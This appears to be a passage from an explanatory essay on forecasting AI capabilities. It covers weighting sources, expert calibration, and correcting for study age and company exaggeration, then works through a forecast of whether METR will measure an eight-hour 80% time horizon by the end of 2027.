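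An AI forecaster who copied that exclusion would lose METR's measurements, most company data and nearly all published forecasts. The IPCC itself could not work from journals alone. Bjurström and Polk counted the references in its 2001 report and found that journal articles made up 84% of those on climate science, but only 36% of those on ways to cut emissions. The glacier error is a better argument for tracing claims back to the original measurement, since the writers would then have found that nobody had measured the date.

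Cooke's method, from Roger Cooke's *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), weights experts by how well they answer test questions whose true answers the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below these values 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. The organisers calculate how probable the expert's pattern of hits and misses would be if the ranges were accurate, then multiply that probability by a score that rewards narrow ranges to get the expert's weight. Experts who do too badly get no weight.

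Suppose two experts each give ranges for ten questions. One true value falls outside the first expert's ranges, and five fall outside the second's, two below and three above. If the other true values fall almost evenly above and below each expert's middle estimates, the calibration scores are about 0.68 and 0.014. Before any adjustment for narrow ranges, the first expert gets 49 times the weight of the second, so a few test questions can result in one expert getting almost all the weight in the forecast.

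Researchers disagree about whether the method beats simple averaging on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Clemen (2008) doubted that it did, while Colson and Cooke (2017) found that it did in most of 33 studies. People who forecast AI have a more basic problem, because their resolved questions are mostly about benchmark scores within a year. Predicting those well justifies giving an expert more weight on next year's scores, but it is much weaker evidence that the expert can forecast productivity in 2035.

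### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to the IPCC's assessments. A large group of experts writes it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of about 30 governments. Its interim edition of May 2024 accepted sources that had not been peer reviewed and listed signs of quality. A good source makes an original contribution, engages with earlier research, explains its methods and limitations, answers objections fairly and has influenced other scientists. The January 2025 edition also put an asterisk beside any reference that an AI company had published, and beside preprints with at least half their authors at for-profit AI companies.

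The asterisk marks sources that have an interest, but not the direction in which that interest might bias them. A company's score on a mathematics test and its claim that a model is safe get the same mark. Influence is also an awkward test of quality in this field, because the newest results matter most and have had no time to become influential.

The International AI Safety Report also had trouble staying current. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and within weeks OpenAI announced its results for o3. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, added a note about them rather than wait for the next annual edition. In October 2025 the report's team began publishing shorter updates between editions.

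### Age and exaggeration in the same units

None of these schemes shows how to choose between a careful but outdated result and a recent one that is too favorable. Forecasters can compare the two by converting both errors into months of progress.

*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) has recently grown by about 15 points a year. In Iacono's audit, the median model age was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints. At Epoch's rate, the best score would rise by about 16 points in 395 days and 2 points in 56. Both figures increase with any time between publication and reading.

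Iacono warns against discounting older results by a fixed amount for their age, because a newer model may do no better on a test where the old one already scored near the maximum.

To correct a result for age, a forecaster needs to know which model was tested. If a paper tested a model with an ECI of 140 and the best score is now 165, the gap is 25 points, and the forecaster can look up how models at both levels do on similar tasks. If the paper reports only that "AI" failed, it could have tested almost any model. The ages in Iacono's sample ran from 11 to 939 days, so at 15 points a year the correction ranges from half a point to 39 points. Even for the middle half of the sample, it ranges from 3 to 20 points. Only seven of the 40 papers and reports identified the exact version tested.

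For a company's exaggeration, the conversion is

months of exaggeration = 12 × overstatement ÷ yearly rise in the score

SPAR's comparison of company and independent scores found an average gap of five points, which matters much more on some tests than on others. The rises here come from the outcomes Epoch AI compared with the AI Digest forecasts.

| Benchmark | Rise in the best score during 2025 | What a 5-point overstatement is worth |
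|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.2 points | 6.5 months |
| FrontierMath | 16.7 points | 3.6 months |
| Cybench | 47 points | 1.3 months |
| OSWorld | 48.1 points | 1.2 months |

A flattering choice of tests can throw a forecast off by about as much as the worst of these errors. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the difference was about six months. OpenAI reported a score of 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, while Epoch measured 10% for the released model. That gap equals about 11 months of progress at the 2025 rate, although part of it came from the computing power OpenAI used.

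All of these are smaller than the median journal article's lag of 13 months. So an uncorrected company score will usually be a more accurate guide to what the best AI can do today than an uncorrected journal article, and a recent preprint that names its model will often be better than either. The order reverses for claims about people and institutions, which lose little accuracy with age. Exaggeration in a claim about private research can't be converted to months, because there is no yearly rise to divide it by.

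### One question and its starting point

Suppose the question is whether an AI system will complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by the end of 2027. The question needs a rule for settling it, because two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about the answer. Here, the answer counts as yes if METR, or another independent tester using its method, publishes an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours for any model by 31 December 2027. If nobody publishes a suitable measurement, the question is void.

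METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, but Naam reads METR's chart as showing about four hours. If his reading is right, the model had already passed the expert panel's forecasts for the end of 2026. It was just short of them by METR's figure.

Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes log₂(8/3.1), or 1.4, doublings. At a doubling time of four months, that takes between five and six months, which puts the milestone in autumn 2026. At the older doubling time of seven months, it takes just under ten months, which puts it in early 2027. The deadline is almost 20 months after the May measurement, so the answer will be no only if the doubling time is longer than 14 months, twice the older estimate.

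The starting point could be wrong. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models had not changed. A 55% error is about 0.6 of a doubling. If the May figure were too high by that much, the true value would be two hours, and even doubling every seven months would bring it to eight hours by July 2027.

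The rate could be wrong too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's results for 26 AI models without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. He found that tasks barely get harder as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best 80% horizon was still only 55 minutes in December 2025, so part of the fast trend came from that easier range. Progress from three hours to eight may be slower than a straight line suggests.

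### Checking for newer data

On 20 November 2026 METR released new measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

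A forecaster should check METR's newest table first, because one model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would settle the question. If no model qualifies, the forecaster should start from the newest figures but not join them to the old trend, since a change of tasks can look like progress or hide it. A calculation that uses the earlier doubling times and the panel's answers should still start from the May figure, because they refer to the earlier tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so longer tasks should make a measurement near eight hours more dependable.

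Epoch's index gives a second, more current estimate. Naam reports a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. At 15 points a year, it would double every four months. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), which would mean a doubling every 3.7 months.

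The same conversion suggests that AI may already have reached the milestone. Naam compared benchmark-based horizons with real work, and those horizons come to 8.8 hours for OpenAI (33 times 16 minutes) and 6.2 hours for Google (41 times nine minutes). They are inferred from other tests, so they don't settle a question about published time horizons, but they make a yes answer much more likely.

### What the other sources add

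The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave later dates, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, but it started from a best known horizon of 1.5 hours, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. If the dates mean the middle of each year, the experts expected about 21 months per doubling and the superforecasters about 11. At those rates, the 1.4 doublings left in May 2026 would take until autumn 2028 for the experts and August 2027 for the superforecasters. The deadline falls between the two, so 50% is a fair estimate of the probability the panel would give after this update.

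The experts' two answers also fit together oddly, because they imply an abrupt slowdown. Their forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months, but going from there to eight hours in mid-2030 implies a doubling every 34 months. Each forecast is the median answer to a separate question, so there may be no single expert who held both views. The panel would still need a reason to expect such a slowdown, and forecasters have more often been too low than too high on benchmarks.

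Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that, if the trend held, AI systems could in 2027 manage tasks that take a person weeks. METR's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours in May, and at four months per doubling it would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in early 2027. Anyone extending METR's trend would get the same result, so Anthropic's statement adds no evidence on this question and gets no weight, whether or not the company is optimistic.

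A forecaster should count METR's November report on Anthropic once and Naam's data once, however many essays cite them. Many people moved their forecasts earlier after the METR report, as thezvi describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the report the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm. On the other side, Hanania takes the key chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* from Naam.

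Naam's evidence from real work is the main reason for doubt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up to the September post, gave new success rates for research tasks that staff hand to AI agents. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's logistic curve to those figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges, gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, and an 80% horizon that rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% result agrees with Naam's reading that this horizon stayed near 15 minutes, although he used more data and adjusted for faulty requests. The fit is rough because two points determine the curve exactly and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the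 tasks measured.

One explanation is that some requests are unclear or impossible as written. If one in five are, no model can succeed on more than 80%. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

These records cover different tasks from METR's, but they show that reliability can lag while models get better at long tasks. If METR's 80% horizon grew as slowly as the one fitted to OpenAI's tasks, doubling about every 19 months, it would reach eight hours in the summer of 2028, after the deadline. If it grew as fast as the 50% horizon, it would reach that length around the end of 2026. A 35% chance gives somewhat more weight to the slower rate because the question is about 80% reliability.

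### Weights and the result

A forecaster who had only METR's trend might give a probability of 95%, allowing for a faulty starting point or a long slowdown, including a deliberate one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a deliberate slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. A forecaster who had only the estimate from Epoch's index might also give 95%.

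METR's trend gets half the weight because it measures what will settle the question, and METR has no commercial interest in the answer. The trend's weakness is that it relies on a small number of long tasks. Witkin's objections, that the tasks are artificial and the human sample is small, affect what a time horizon means more than whether METR will publish one of eight hours. Epoch's index gets only 15% because the rule that converts it into hours comes from METR's results. The panel gets 20% and OpenAI's records get 15%.

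To combine the estimates, the forecaster can average their log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), using the weights:

0.50 × 2.94 + 0.15 × 2.94 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.15 × (−0.62) = 1.82

That corresponds to odds of about 6.2 to 1, or a probability of 86%. To see how much the result depends on one source, the forecaster removes it and scales up the remaining weights so they add up to one again.

| Source | Probability from this source alone | Weight | Forecast without it |
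|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend | 95% | 50% | 67% |
| Epoch's index, converted into hours | 95% | 15% | 84% |
| Expert panel, updated | 50% | 20% | 91% |
| OpenAI's records of real tasks | 35% | 15% | 90% |
| Anthropic's statement | Repeats METR's trend | 0% | 86% |

The first row understates how much the forecast depends on METR. Epoch's index can't be converted into hours without METR's data, so losing METR means removing both, which leaves 43%. Even the panel's 50% uses METR's May figure as its new starting point. An undiscovered fault in METR's method would therefore distort the forecast far more than losing any other source would.

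The chance is much lower for real work. For agents to complete eight-hour tasks from OpenAI's own research at 80% reliability, the length of task they can handle would have to double almost five times from 16 minutes in the 14 months after October 2026. That is a doubling time of under three months. The records show no sign of such a pace at 80% reliability, so the chance is perhaps 5%. This lower figure is the relevant one for a reader who wants to know whether companies can hand over a day's work without checking it.

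### The objection about false precision

The weights are guesses, though the arithmetic makes them look like measurements. No study shows that METR should get a weight of 50% rather than 40%. The four probabilities are also judgements. Taking a plain weighted average of the percentages would lower the forecast from 86% to 77%. Equal weights for the four sources would give 79%, and doubling the panel's weight would give 80%.

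It is best to round the result and report the range. Reasonable choices give between 77% and 91%, so "about 85%" is as exact as the evidence allows. Disagreements about which tasks to use matter much more than disagreements about the panel's weight. A different choice of tasks changes the forecast by about 80 points, while moving the panel's weight from 20% to 40% changes it by six.

Forecasters who don't write down their weights still use them, but readers can't find mistakes in them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows why it helps to be explicit. In January she forecast that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with an 80% chance of it being above about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. When METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 only weeks later, she could see that she had probably been too cautious and say by how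 much, which she couldn't have done with a vague forecast of "continued progress". She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

Sarma and colleagues object instead to planning around a single number. They advise decision-makers to prepare for several plausible futures and to choose in advance which events would make them reconsider. One of their examples is an AI system completing multi-week software projects on its own. Probabilities can still help with this planning. A forecast near 85% that models will pass such tests justifies preparing for those models now, while a forecast near 5% for real research tasks is a reason to keep people checking the work.

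### A short procedure

The steps that mattered most in the example apply to other forecasts about AI.

1. Write the question so that a stranger could settle it, including who must measure the result and on which tasks. Decide what happens if nobody measures it.
2. Find the newest independent measurement of that quantity, with the model's name and the test date. If it already answers the question, stop.
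3. Trace every other claim to the person or organisation that first collected the data. Combine claims that share an origin, and give no weight to those that only repeat it.
4. Correct each remaining source for age and for any known bias, in months of progress where possible. If a source does not name its model, widen the range instead of guessing.
5. Write down the probability that each source would support alone, and a weight with a one-line reason. Give the most weight to sources that measure the thing that will settle the question.
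6. Combine them, then remove each source in turn, along with anything derived from it. If one removal changes the answer a lot, spend the remaining time checking that source.
7. Publish a rounded figure with its range and date, and name the next result that should change it.
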